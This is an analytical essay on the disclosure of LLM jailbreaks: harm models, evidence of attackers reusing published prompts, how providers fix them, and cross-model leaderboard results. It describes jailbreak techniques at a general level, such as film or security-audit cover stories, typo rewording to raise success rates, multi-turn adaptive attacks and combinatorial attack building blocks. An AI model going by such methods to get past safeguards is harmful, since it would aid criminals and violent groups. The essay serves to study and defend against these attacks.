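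Lohn and Hoffman therefore wanted finders to inform users as well as vendors, and to supply working exploits more often so that users could test their own systems. They disagreed with the British government's policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is vulnerable by design. The government reasoned that fixing one flaw in such software brings no security benefit, but Lohn and Hoffman replied that users can still protect themselves in other ways, such as by adding a second sensor or turning off a feature.

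This advice works for a company whose security camera might be fooled, but not for jailbreaks, because the user who receives the exploit may be the attacker. Published jailbreaks are also more useful to attackers than the exploits Lohn and Hoffman had in mind. A researcher who tests a prompt on a public chatbot is working under real conditions, so a criminal can often paste the same words and get a similar result, at least until the provider reacts.

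Their warning about patches holds up better. Cattell and colleagues similarly note that fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. A provider can now avoid some of that work by updating a classifier instead of the model. But a stricter classifier blocks more harmless requests, so the fix still reduces performance.

The British argument is also plausible for jailbreaks. If a model has hundreds of working universal jailbreaks, fixing one barely improves its security and, by the same reasoning, publishing one barely helps attackers. Disclosure matters most for a well-protected model with few known weaknesses.

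### Who is harmed, and who can fix the flaw

When criminals exploit a flaw in a hospital's server software, the hospital owns the flawed system, suffers the damage and can install the patch. If a criminal instead jailbreaks a chatbot to write ransomware and attacks the hospital with it, the hospital doesn't own the chatbot, can't fix it, and may never learn that he used one. The intended victims of the terrorist group Boko Haram couldn't update a chatbot's safeguards either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the group trains its members in jailbreaking to help plan attacks.

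This weakens one of the oldest arguments for full disclosure, that users have a right to protect themselves. Publishing a jailbreak mostly tells potential victims about a danger they can't remove. They can sometimes strengthen their other defences. For instance, a hospital might patch its servers sooner if it hears that chatbots are helping people write ransomware, but a general warning is enough for that, and the hospital doesn't need to see the prompt.

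The difference also changes how much fixes reduce exposure. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same server software and 90 install a patch. Attackers can now use the flaw against only the other ten. Now suppose ten equally capable chatbots have the same weakness and nine developers fix it. An attacker can still use the tenth chatbot against all 100 hospitals. Software exposure is roughly the sum of the unpatched targets, so each patch reduces it, while exposure to a jailbreak depends mainly on whether at least one sufficiently capable model remains vulnerable.

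This distinction between software and AI isn't perfect. Criminals also use hijacked computers to attack other people, so an unpatched computer can be a tool too. Prompt injection usually harms the model's user, whose business may have connected the model to its email or files. The business can limit what the model is allowed to do, and it needs to know about the danger. The software findings, along with CSET's advice to inform users, should therefore apply better to prompt injection than to jailbreaks.

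### A formula for the harm after publication

These considerations fit into a short formula:

H = m × ∫ A(t)v(t) dt

H is the total harm over some period. A(t) is the number of attempts per day at time t, and v(t) is the share of them that still work. Their product is the number of successes per day, and the integral adds these up over the period. The last factor, m, is the capability gain, measured as the extra harm from each success. It equals 1 if nothing else offers the same help, and is close to 0 if something else is nearly as good.

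The numbers below are invented and cover the 365 days after publication. One column assumes a steady 100 attempts per day. The other assumes that attempts start at 100 per day and halve about every three weeks (100 × exp(−t/30)), because attacks on software flaws tend to decline eventually.

| Case | v | m | H, steady attempts | H, declining attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that users patch gradually | exp(−t/60) | 1 | about 5,990 | 2,000 |
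| Hosted model, published 14 days before a 99% fix | 1 for 14 days, then 0.01 | 1 | 1,751 | 1,138 |
| Hosted model, published on the day of the fix | 0.01 | 1 | 365 | 30 |
| Open-weight model, never fixed | 1 | 1 | 36,500 | 3,000 |
| The same, with close substitutes available | 1 | 0.01 | 365 | 30 |

In the software case, 37 per cent of computers are still unpatched after 60 days, and this slow patching causes most of the harm. For the hosted model published early, if attempts stay steady, the 14 days before the fix contribute 14 × 100 = 1,400 successes and the other 351 days contribute 351. Waiting for the fix before publishing would have prevented 79 per cent of the harm, or 97 per cent if attempts decline. An embargo that ends with a working fix is especially valuable when interest peaks early.

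The result for open weights depends almost entirely on m. The same unfixed flaw is either the worst case in the table or one of the mildest, depending on whether attackers have a good substitute. How often they have one is a separate empirical question.

Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure brings attacks forward without changing the total, and suggested that firms respond faster to it. If so, A rose early but v fell sooner. The formula also helps explain why this finding may not carry over to AI. With a hosted model, the developer controls most of v and can start work after a private report. Publication would bring the early attempts without necessarily ending them sooner. The total should stay flat only if publicity makes the developer fix the flaw much sooner.

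How much sooner publication must bring the fix depends on how many attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Suppose a finder can either report privately and never publish, or publish immediately, which leads to a fix after 14 days and a total harm of 1,751. If attackers would have made five attempts a day without publication, publishing does less harm only if the developer would otherwise have taken more than about 350 days to make the same fix. At 50 attempts a day, the threshold falls to about 32 days. Immediate publication is therefore easiest to defend when attackers already use the flaw widely and the developer is slow.

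Adding up successes this way assumes that each one is equally harmful. That may be reasonable for routine fraud, but one success in building a biological weapon could do more harm than thousands of other successes. For such dangers, even the 365 successes after a 99 per cent fix would be far too many, and the average is less informative than the chance of a single disaster.

### One provider that never fixes the flaw

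The hosted cases so far assume that a blocked attacker gives up. Suppose instead that the same published jailbreak also works on a second, equally capable hosted model whose provider never fixes it. If attackers can switch freely, the share of attempts that succeed somewhere stays at 1. With 100 attempts a day, total harm rises to 36,500 whether the finder publishes 14 days before the first company's fix or on the same day, so waiting for that company alone does not reduce harm.

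Not all attackers will switch, because some don't have an account with the other company and others won't think of trying. But even if only one in ten blocked attempts succeeds on the second model, harm after publication increases from 365 to about 3,980 if the finder publishes on the day of the fix, and from 1,751 to about 5,230 if the finder publishes 14 days early. The embargo still prevents some harm, but a much smaller share of the total.

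*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that failures may transfer between models and recommends a coordination centre to pass reports to everyone affected. Some companies are not well prepared to receive these reports. Among 264 AI vendors examined in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), 36 per cent had no disclosure channel, although the sample included many companies that don't make leading models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, with evidence that the jailbreak produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the flaw without telling him, but he had no way to know whether publishing was safe.

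Publication also matters less if the unfixed competitor already gives the same help without a jailbreak, or with a well-known one. Attackers then gain almost nothing from a new technique, and m is close to zero. Publication is dangerous when a capable model was well protected until the technique was published and its provider then does nothing.

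## Do attackers reuse published jailbreaks?

People copy jailbreaks from each other. Researchers have tracked this in online communities, and Google has caught government-backed hackers pasting public prompts into its Gemini chatbot. There is much less evidence that published jailbreaks lead to serious harm, and no public study seems to have counted real misuse of a jailbreak before and after its publication.

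### Prompts shared in online communities

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early survey, collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. The prompts dated from December 2022 to December 2023, and users of those platforms had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79 per cent posted only one, while 28 kept posting and refining them for more than 100 days. The researchers grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the 11 larger families came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days.

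The researchers suggest that people spread the prompts that work best, but their own tests only weakly support this. On GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, prompts from the larger families succeeded 68.5 per cent of the time, compared with 64.4 per cent for a sample from the smaller ones.

For the main test, they combined 55 prompts from the larger families with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, and asked each question five times. They counted a success whenever the model answered the question. These are some of the results for GPT-3.5:

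| Subject of the question | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| All 13 subjects | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |

The jailbreaks made the model much more likely to answer requests about fraud and malware. The model almost always answered lobbying requests without a jailbreak, and the average jailbreak made it slightly less likely to answer.

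Five prompts succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest had been online for over 240 days, though it may not have worked throughout. Tests of the same prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5 give better evidence of how long prompts keep working. Average success was 68.5 per cent on the March 2023 version and 67.1 per cent on the June version, but only 10.3 per cent on the November version. Public prompts therefore stayed useful for months in 2023, then most stopped working at about the same time.

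The survey counts posts, so we can't infer from it how many people used the prompts to do harm. One person may post several jailbreaks because they enjoy making a chatbot swear, and people who use jailbreaks to write malware have good reason not to post about them.

### A game that recorded every attack

The closest data to real attack counts come from Tensor Trust, an online game about prompt injection. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the game's 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. These records include players' tests of their own defences.

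Each player protects a virtual bank account by writing instructions for a language model. Other players try to break in by submitting text that makes the model reply "access granted". The owner can later read the full text of every attack on the account, so after a successful attack the owner has a copy of text that works.

To find out whether victims used these copies, the researchers compared each attack a player received with up to five others that had been sent to similar players in the previous 24 hours but never reached that player. They then checked which texts the player used against somebody else within a week:

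| What happened to the player | Share of texts reused |
|---|---|
| The attack broke into the account | 10.0% |
| The attack revealed the access code | 7.4% |
| The attack nearly worked | 1.0% |
| The attack failed | 0.72% |
| The player never received the attack | 0.03% |

Over two weeks, 81 per cent of the reuse of successful attacks happened on the first day. Copied attacks worked better than new ones. Players succeeded 16.4 per cent of the time with texts they had already received, compared with 4.1 per cent for texts that nobody had used before.

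Seeing a successful attack rarely turned a player into an attacker. Players who had attacked nobody in the previous week were only 0.4 percentage points more likely to reuse a successful attack than a failed one. Among those who had made at least 50 attacks, the difference was 17.4 points. A successful attack also didn't make victims noticeably more likely to attack someone in the following week, but mainly changed which text they used when they did. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, publishing one would help existing attackers succeed more often but wouldn't create many new attackers.

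Chen and colleagues found that owners returned within a week after only 27 per cent of break-ins, but when they did, they changed the account's defence 78 per cent of the time. After such changes, similar attacks succeeded against these players 22 per cent of the time, down from 52 per cent. Against everybody else, they still succeeded roughly a quarter of the time, about as often as before. The copied text therefore remained useful, much as a jailbreak does when one developer blocks it and others don't.

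The game differs from real misuse in ways that probably encourage copying. Its rules reward players for attacking each other, and everyone who plays has some interest in attacks. A player only has to make the model say two words, whereas a criminal needs a correct, detailed answer. The 10 per cent figure therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate for jailbreaks. The large gap between reuse of successful and failed attacks is more likely to apply outside the game, since attackers of any kind prefer something they have seen work.

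### What Google has seen in Gemini

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes how government-backed hackers used Gemini. Google, which tracks these groups through many technical signals, identified their activity on Gemini and examined their prompts. This method should find both failed and successful jailbreaks if Google can link the user to a known group.

Google found only a handful of cases in which hackers pasted in public jailbreak prompts, usually with a short request of their own at the end, such as for ransomware. Gemini gave one group simple code for converting data between formats but refused to write it in another programming language. The group then used another public prompt to ask for a tool that floods a website with traffic. Gemini refused again, and the group gave up. Google reports that none of the jailbreak attempts got past Gemini's safety controls.

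Some attackers do reuse published jailbreaks, but these hackers did so rarely and gained almost nothing. One likely reason is that Google can read public prompts too, and the report reproduces one from a public code repository. The hackers also had less need for jailbreaks, because Gemini helped them with translation, research on their targets and routine coding without them.

However, Google was assessing its own product and could examine only the groups it had identified. Groups that put more work into their jailbreaks may also hide their identities better. Other tests were less reassuring. According to The Indian Express, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models in 2025, and more than 80 per cent of their attacks on Google's and OpenAI's models worked. Their prompts focused on misinformation, which may be easier to obtain than malware.

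More recently, attackers seem to have relied on cover stories suited to the task. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that groups linked to China and North Korea used invented expert roles to get help finding software flaws. One group presented its work as a security audit of a router. A story like this is harder to block than a famous prompt because real security researchers make similar requests. The report doesn't cover where the groups learned the method or how often it worked. It states that, in early 2026, attackers had found no breakthrough way around the core security of leading models.

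The same report describes PromptSpy, a malicious Android program that sends Gemini a fixed prompt. The prompt gives the model a harmless role, then requests instructions for operating the phone's screen. Every infected phone can reuse the prompt with no further work from its author. PromptSpy could also record the gestures that unlock a phone, although Google found no apps containing it in its app store. The people who put the jailbreak in their program are the ones reusing it, and the report doesn't connect it to anything published.

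The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's monitoring also found that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. The article doesn't mention a published jailbreak either. These cases show that safeguards fail to stop some dangerous users, but not whether publishing fewer jailbreaks would have made a difference.

### Boko Haram and Russian cybercriminals

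The reports about Boko Haram come from a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich at the University of Cambridge. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Both of the group's factions had set up teams to work with chatbots.

The ISIS-backed terror group learned to jailbreak mainly through training. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that foreign operatives held repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025, in which they gave commanders laptops and explained how to prompt and jailbreak. Around 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session.

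The methods for getting around AI restrictions were simple. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that group members claimed to need details for a film, or tried another model when the first one refused. One commander called the restrictions manageable. In a passage quoted by ADF Magazine, Juelich concluded that AI had helped with attack planning and the design of explosive devices, and that users had "successfully circumvented some safeguards".

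This is the most direct evidence that a violent group passes jailbreaks from person to person, but it is weak evidence about the effect of publishing them. The trainers may have found their methods online, but anybody could think of pretending to write a film, so Boko Haram would probably have lost little if researchers had never published a full prompt.

It's also uncertain how much difference the jailbreaks made. Former members may misremember or exaggerate what they asked and what it achieved, and a researcher can't tell from an interview whether the model's answers were right. Models might have answered some of their questions, such as how to jump trenches on motorcycles, without a jailbreak. ASIS International also cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused only 57 per cent of prompts taken from real terrorism cases, so attackers may often not need one. Most of the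 use Juelich describes dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved significantly since then.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks is harder to assess, because they don't say which jailbreaks or where they came from. Google's May 2026 report describes two cases that sound similar. Suspected Russian groups hid malware among filler code written by AI, and criminals of unstated nationality planned a mass attack with a zero-day exploit that an AI model had probably helped them develop. Google doesn't attribute either case to a jailbreak. The claim about Russian cybercriminals may well be true, but it isn't evidence that criminals reuse published jailbreaks.

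### What it costs to reuse a jailbreak

Copying a jailbreak is easier than reusing most software exploits. An attacker with an exploit must find computers that still have the flaw, and the exploit may crash or fail on some of them. A person with a jailbreak already knows where the chatbot is and only has to paste in some text. If the model refuses, trying again takes a few seconds and may cost a few cents.

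Other costs can still be substantial. A simple formula for the average cost of one useful answer is:

cost per useful answer = (c + bL) / (pq)

Here c is the cost of one attempt, b is the chance that it gets the attacker's account closed, and L is the cost of replacing the account. The model answers with probability p, and its answer is good enough to use with probability q.

Suppose each attempt costs one cent and one attempt in ten gets a useful answer. If the provider never closes accounts, a useful answer costs 10 cents. If 5 per cent of attempts lead to a ban and a new account costs $20, the cost per useful answer rises to $10.10. If a new account costs only $1, it falls to 60 cents. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why cheap accounts can matter more to an attacker than a slightly better prompt.

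Attackers put money and effort into getting accounts. Google found one China-linked group trying to use a script that automatically registers premium accounts and completes the checks that the user is human. Another combined Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into a shared pool. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Boko Haram members used multiple accounts, and ISIS gave some of them paid subscriptions.

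An attacker can also raise p by rewording a prompt that has stopped working. Shen and colleagues took the most successful prompt on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which worked 47.7 per cent of the time, and put random typing errors in a tenth of its words. Its success rate rose to 85.7 per cent when they kept trying new versions. The other rewording methods they tested would also typically have taken fewer than ten attempts. Providers have stronger safeguards now, so the exact figures are out of date, but an old public prompt may still be a useful starting point.

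A jailbroken model doesn't necessarily give good answers, which lowers q. One family of prompts in the survey made the model swear constantly. When the researchers used it to ask about joint pain, the model suggested taking painkillers or cutting off the user's arms. Another prompt had the model play such a narrow character that it refused to write campaign emails, which it had agreed to write without the jailbreak. Shen and colleagues would have counted the joint pain response as a success if it answered the question, so jailbreak success rates can greatly overstate how much useful help attackers receive.

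How much a jailbreak degrades a model's answers probably depends on the method. Asking the model to play an abusive character can distort everything it writes, while a false story about a security audit may leave the technical answer intact. If attackers are moving from elaborate characters to realistic cover stories, they may also be getting better answers.

Wrong answers matter more in some crimes than in others. A hacker can run a piece of code and ask the model to correct it, so a few mistakes only slow him down, but someone building a bomb may not survive one. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." He clearly trusted the answers. That trust endangers both the attacker and his victims if a jailbreak makes answers less accurate without making them look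 worse.

Writing a new jailbreak also often takes little effort. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) had 92 people with different kinds of expertise write jailbreaks, then tested a program that generates them automatically. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people with limited technical backgrounds learned to write effective jailbreaks. Attackers therefore have less reason to reuse old jailbreaks than old software exploits. In Tensor Trust, about three quarters of attacks used a text that nobody had submitted before. But those new texts produced only about half of the successful break-ins, so a proven attack still had considerable value.

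### Hoarding and trade

Public jailbreaks may not be the ones that serious attackers rely on. Some people keep a new jailbreak private so they can use it before AI companies fix it, The Indian Express reports. On Discord, where people join chat groups by invitation, Shen and colleagues saw users explicitly ask each other not to repost prompts in public. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to spread from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Across the larger families, jailbreaks took an average of 23 days to reach the websites.

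It is risky to judge all jailbreaks by the public ones. If people publish a jailbreak only when they have finished with it or expect it to stop working soon, public prompts will look less effective than private ones. The failed attempts Google saw in Gemini are consistent with this, since a hacker with an effective private jailbreak had no need to copy a public one.

Publishing a jailbreak that a few criminals already use in secret lets more people try it, but those criminals may lose it once the developer notices. A researcher who finds a jailbreak usually can't tell whether others already have it, and she can't assume that nobody does, because people who hoard jailbreaks try to keep them secret.

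There is some evidence that people sell access to jailbroken models. Shen and colleagues cite research that found jailbreak prompts in underground services, and they observed users on prompt-sharing websites packaging prompts with models as a kind of service. Selling access instead of the prompt itself makes sense because the customer never has to see the text, which they could otherwise copy and resell. Google warns that tools for combining accounts could also help people resell unauthorised access to models.

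Jailbreak finders could sell to criminals directly. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that some researchers may have an incentive to sell jailbreaks on a black market if they lack a legitimate, well-paid way to report them. This is a reason to expect a trade, but it doesn't show how large the trade is.

None of these accounts includes jailbreak prices, which would help show whether attackers reuse published jailbreaks. If criminals paid thousands of dollars for private jailbreaks while hundreds of public ones were free, the public ones presumably would not do everything criminals wanted. If criminals paid almost nothing, either the free ones would be good enough or there would be little demand for jailbreaks.

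### The missing before-and-after count

The software studies used records of attacks, and the equivalent for jailbreaks of hosted models is the provider's conversation logs. Google's reports draw on such logs, but they describe selected cases and don't follow a particular jailbreak over time.

To do this, a provider would need records from before publication. Anthropic normally keeps Fable 5 data for no more than 30 days, so a search that began on publication day could look back only a month. If people who hoard jailbreaks use them for as long before publication as the attackers in Bilge and Dumitras's study used zero-days, the search would miss most of the early use.

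The provider would also have to recognise reworded versions. Tensor Trust compared short strings of characters and treated texts with enough strings in common as one family. That works for edited copies, but it would miss two prompts that used the same cover story in different words, which is how a published idea might spread.

Even a perfect count of attempts could overstate the rise in malicious use, because most people who try a new jailbreak may just be curious. Suppose daily uses of a technique rise from 20 to 1,000 after somebody publishes it, but reviewers judge that malicious uses rise only from 10 to 30. Suppose also that most of the attackers using the new jailbreak have switched from an old one, so malicious attempts with all techniques combined rise from 200 to 205 a day. Use of the technique would have increased fifty-fold, but malicious attempts overall would have risen by only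 2.5 per cent.

Successes could still rise much faster than attempts if the new jailbreak works better. So the provider would need to record which attempts produced useful help, for both privately reported and published jailbreaks.

One company's logs show only part of how attackers reuse jailbreaks. An attacker with accounts at three providers may fail with a jailbreak on Gemini and then succeed with it on Claude, and Google would see only the failure. One persistent attacker who registers accounts automatically can also look like a hundred new ones.

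Providers have several reasons to keep even partial data private. The logs contain customers' conversations, and a detailed account of what the provider detected would help attackers avoid detection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a developer's records of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Weekly totals for each published technique would avoid most of the privacy problem, but outsiders would still have to trust the provider's judgement about which users were malicious and which answers were dangerous.

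## How quickly are hosted models fixed, and does the fix hold?

Hosted models have almost no patch lag, which is the time users take to install an available fix. But the provider first has to notice the jailbreak and find a fix that works, and attackers can use the jailbreak in the meantime. Other providers may take even longer.

### Four delays

The full delay includes noticing the jailbreak, building a fix, deploying it, and waiting for other providers to do the same. Suppose criminals start using a jailbreak on 1 March. The provider notices on 20 March, then finishes a new classifier on 25 March and deploys it the same day. Its model was exposed for 24 days, with no patch lag. If the jailbreak also works on a rival's model, and the rival fixes it on 10 June, an attacker with accounts at both companies could use it for 101 days.

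Developers can learn of a jailbreak immediately if a friendly researcher finds it first. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies described how his team at the UK's AI Security Institute found attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, reported them and helped to fix them. Developers take longer to notice a jailbreak if criminals find it first and keep quiet. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which relays a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025. Experts who later read some of the conversations judged part of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved, but only after those users had received answers.

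A company might block a single jailbreak prompt within a day, but a general fix for that class of prompts can take very long to build. Digital Trends reports that by 2024, OpenAI's own tests had shown that prolonged questioning could get dangerous biological guidance out of ChatGPT. Two years later, researchers at Cisco still got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering conversations gradually.

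Deploying a fix to a hosted model is almost instant, except when the provider keeps older versions available. The provider then has to protect each version, and a customer may still be using the weakest.

### Four kinds of fix

Providers have several ways to respond to a jailbreak, and the quickest ones are usually the narrowest.

| Fix | Cost to legitimate users | How a variant fares |
|---|---|---|
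| Block a known string of text | Almost none, since few harmless requests contain it | A small change of wording may be enough |
| Train a classifier on examples | It blocks some harmless requests that resemble the examples | Many close variants fail, but unfamiliar ones may work |
| Retrain the model | The model may refuse more often or get worse at other tasks | It depends on whether the model learned a general rule or only the examples |
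| Ban accounts | Severe for anyone banned by mistake, none for others | The technique still works from another account |

Blocking exact prompts helps mainly against people who copy and paste them. In 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, built a large set of attacks from public techniques. They rewrote most of the prompts because they expected providers to have already blocked the exact wording. The underlying techniques still worked on some models.

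Among legitimate users, classifiers mostly hinder those whose work resembles misuse. Even if a classifier blocks only one request in a thousand, those requests could all come from virologists. During a hantavirus outbreak, Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make their models refuse many biology questions, because public-health workers and drug developers rely on the answers.

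This is why a fix can't be judged only by how many attacks it stops, since a model that refused every question would stop them all. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of its more than 1,010 adversarial prompts with a similar harmless request, so testers can see whether a model became safer or only more reluctant to answer.

A provider can ban an account without understanding the technique, as soon as it notices what the user is doing and while engineers are still working on the classifier. But the ban comes after the provider has seen misuse, and bans are less effective when new accounts are cheap.

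### Rapid Response

The main experiment on building fixes is in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which Anthropic partly funded. The paper proposed that developers stop trying to make a model that nobody can jailbreak and concentrate on blocking each new technique after seeing a few examples of it.

The researchers used each of six known jailbreak strategies to attack GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. A separate classifier screened the prompts. The researchers then gave the defence one or more successful examples of each strategy and measured how well it blocked both new attacks that used the same strategy and altered versions it had not seen. They also checked how often it refused ordinary questions.

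One example is very little to train on, so a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each strategy, about different forbidden subjects. If the example disguises a request about malware as a story, the imitations might disguise requests about fraud or explosives as stories too. The classifier can then learn to recognise the disguise whatever the subject.

The best of the five methods retrained the classifier on these imitations. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of attacks by 99.6 per cent for the same strategies and by 93.6 per cent for the altered versions. Attacks of both kinds together succeeded about 12 per cent of the time without the imitations and about 1.3 per cent with all of them.

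Another method had a language model write text patterns to filter out, a more flexible form of string blocking. After one example, it also cut the success rate of the same strategies more than fifteenfold, but it did much worse than the retrained classifier on altered versions of them. Two fixes can therefore look almost equally good when they go live but differ greatly once attackers adapt.

The retrained classifier hardly increased refusals of ordinary questions. However, the researchers measured this on conversations filtered to remove inappropriate content, and they had trained the classifier on questions from the same collection. We therefore can't infer how often it would refuse legitimate questions from, for example, a toxicologist.

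Despite its name, the study measured how many examples a defence needs, not how many hours it takes. It also assumed that the provider could recognise harmful answers after sending them, which removes most of the difficulty of detecting an attack. The altered attacks were set in advance, whereas a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works might design attacks around it. They also warn against relying on rapid response where one harmful answer could do great damage. Rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges over a long period, since the provider can still interrupt it.

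### Do the fixes last?

Safeguards have improved since then, largely because companies added more layers. The 2024 defence checked only the incoming prompt. Newer ones may also check the model's private reasoning, its answer and its activations (the internal numbers it computes while producing the answer). An attacker can disguise a prompt or ask for the answer in code, but the model still has to process the real subject to help. A classifier that reads the activations may detect that subject when one that reads only the text does not.

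Davies reported that the time his team needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours, although it still broke every model it tested. Seven hours of expert work may be enough to stop a casual user, but it is less than a working day for a state-backed group.

Retraining the model has a weaker record. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after training it with a new method and having people attack it for about 5,000 hours. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* reports that at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day. One of them, the security company Tenable, used a technique similar to Crescendo, which was among the six strategies in the 2024 experiment. These are companies' claims about their own work, and two of the groups obtained instructions for Molotov cocktails, which are easy to find elsewhere.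 But the claims suggest that old techniques can work in slightly different forms even after a major change to the model. Landymore's *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* describes a Ben-Gurion University study that also found known techniques working on leading models months after the techniques were discovered.

A fix may also hold against a single prompt and fail against a persistent user. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 hosted models from five companies with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 adaptive attacks, in which the attacker could continue the conversation and adapt after a refusal. Cisco found that the success rate on Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19 per cent with single prompts to 11.16 per cent with adaptive attacks, and on GPT-5.4 from 2.74 to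 24.68 per cent. But adaptive attacks succeeded less often than single prompts on all three of Amazon's models. For one version of Grok, the adaptive success rate was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning switched on. A company that tests a fix in only one setting may therefore miss failures that affect customers who use another.

Fixes can also disappear when a new model replaces the old one. In 2025, FAR.AI found that many leading models would try to persuade people to support extremism or violence, without any jailbreak, and disclosed the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that newer versions of all three companies' models then did this much less often, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points. A few months later, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and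 colleagues, 2026) repeated the test and found that GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, but Google's new Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

Software engineers call this a regression, and they guard against it by keeping a test for every flaw they fix and running all the tests on each new version. AI companies could do the same with reported jailbreaks. The Gemini case doesn't show why the problem came back. Google may not have tested for it, or may have tested for it and released the model anyway. Google may also never have made a specific fix, since a model can improve for unrelated reasons.

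None of these studies tracks a fix from its release until someone bypassed it. We know that some fixes fail within months, but not how long a typical one lasts.

### Silent fixes

Attackers can learn about a software flaw by studying its patch, but when a provider updates a classifier on its own servers, they have no patch to study. If the provider also makes no announcement, someone who didn't already know the jailbreak learns nothing from the fix.

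Someone who already knew the attack will notice that it has stopped working and can start probing. Some automated methods send a model thousands of prompts and use its responses to improve the next attempt. They cost more than ready-made attacks, but they can be especially effective against well-defended models. They also create traffic that the provider can notice. How much an attacker learns also depends on what the system reveals. A notice that a classifier blocked the request helps an honest user who has to rephrase a question, but an attacker also learns from it which layer to work on.

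When a company stays silent about a jailbreak, the researcher who reported it may not know when it is safe to publish, and rival companies don't learn that they might have the same weakness. In July 2026 the security company Mindgard showed that a jailbreak it had used to get violent and sexual images from ChatGPT also worked on Grok. A video showed it working over a weekend, but Grok repeatedly refused when reporters tried the prompt themselves, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not comment, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had fixed the jailbreak in the meantime or the reporters had been unlucky, since Mindgard said that the prompt sometimes needed several attempts.

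A provider can avoid part of this problem by privately telling the finder and other developers about a fix. That lets them act on the information while keeping it from most attackers.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

The best evidence on the fourth delay comes from FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited for their claim about universal jailbreaks. (Gleave runs FAR.AI.) Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same set of attacks on four companies' leading models in June and July 2026.

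The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These included ways of framing a request, ways of disguising its text, and follow-up messages. Computers can combine the blocks into more than 100 million attacks. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced jailbreaker.

Each jailbreak was tested on requests for help with attacks in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Those that worked on at least half of a small sample in one domain were tested on a larger sample, and those that passed were tested on all 72 requests in that domain. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the 72. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "universal", because one domain was enough, and most of the universal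 jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one.

An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed that it was detailed, relevant and harmful. In a check against 600 answers that people had labelled, the graders missed 23.6 per cent of the successes and counted 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes, so the totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

FAR.AI's press release (2026) gives these results:

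| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-chosen attacks | Total | Search cost per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

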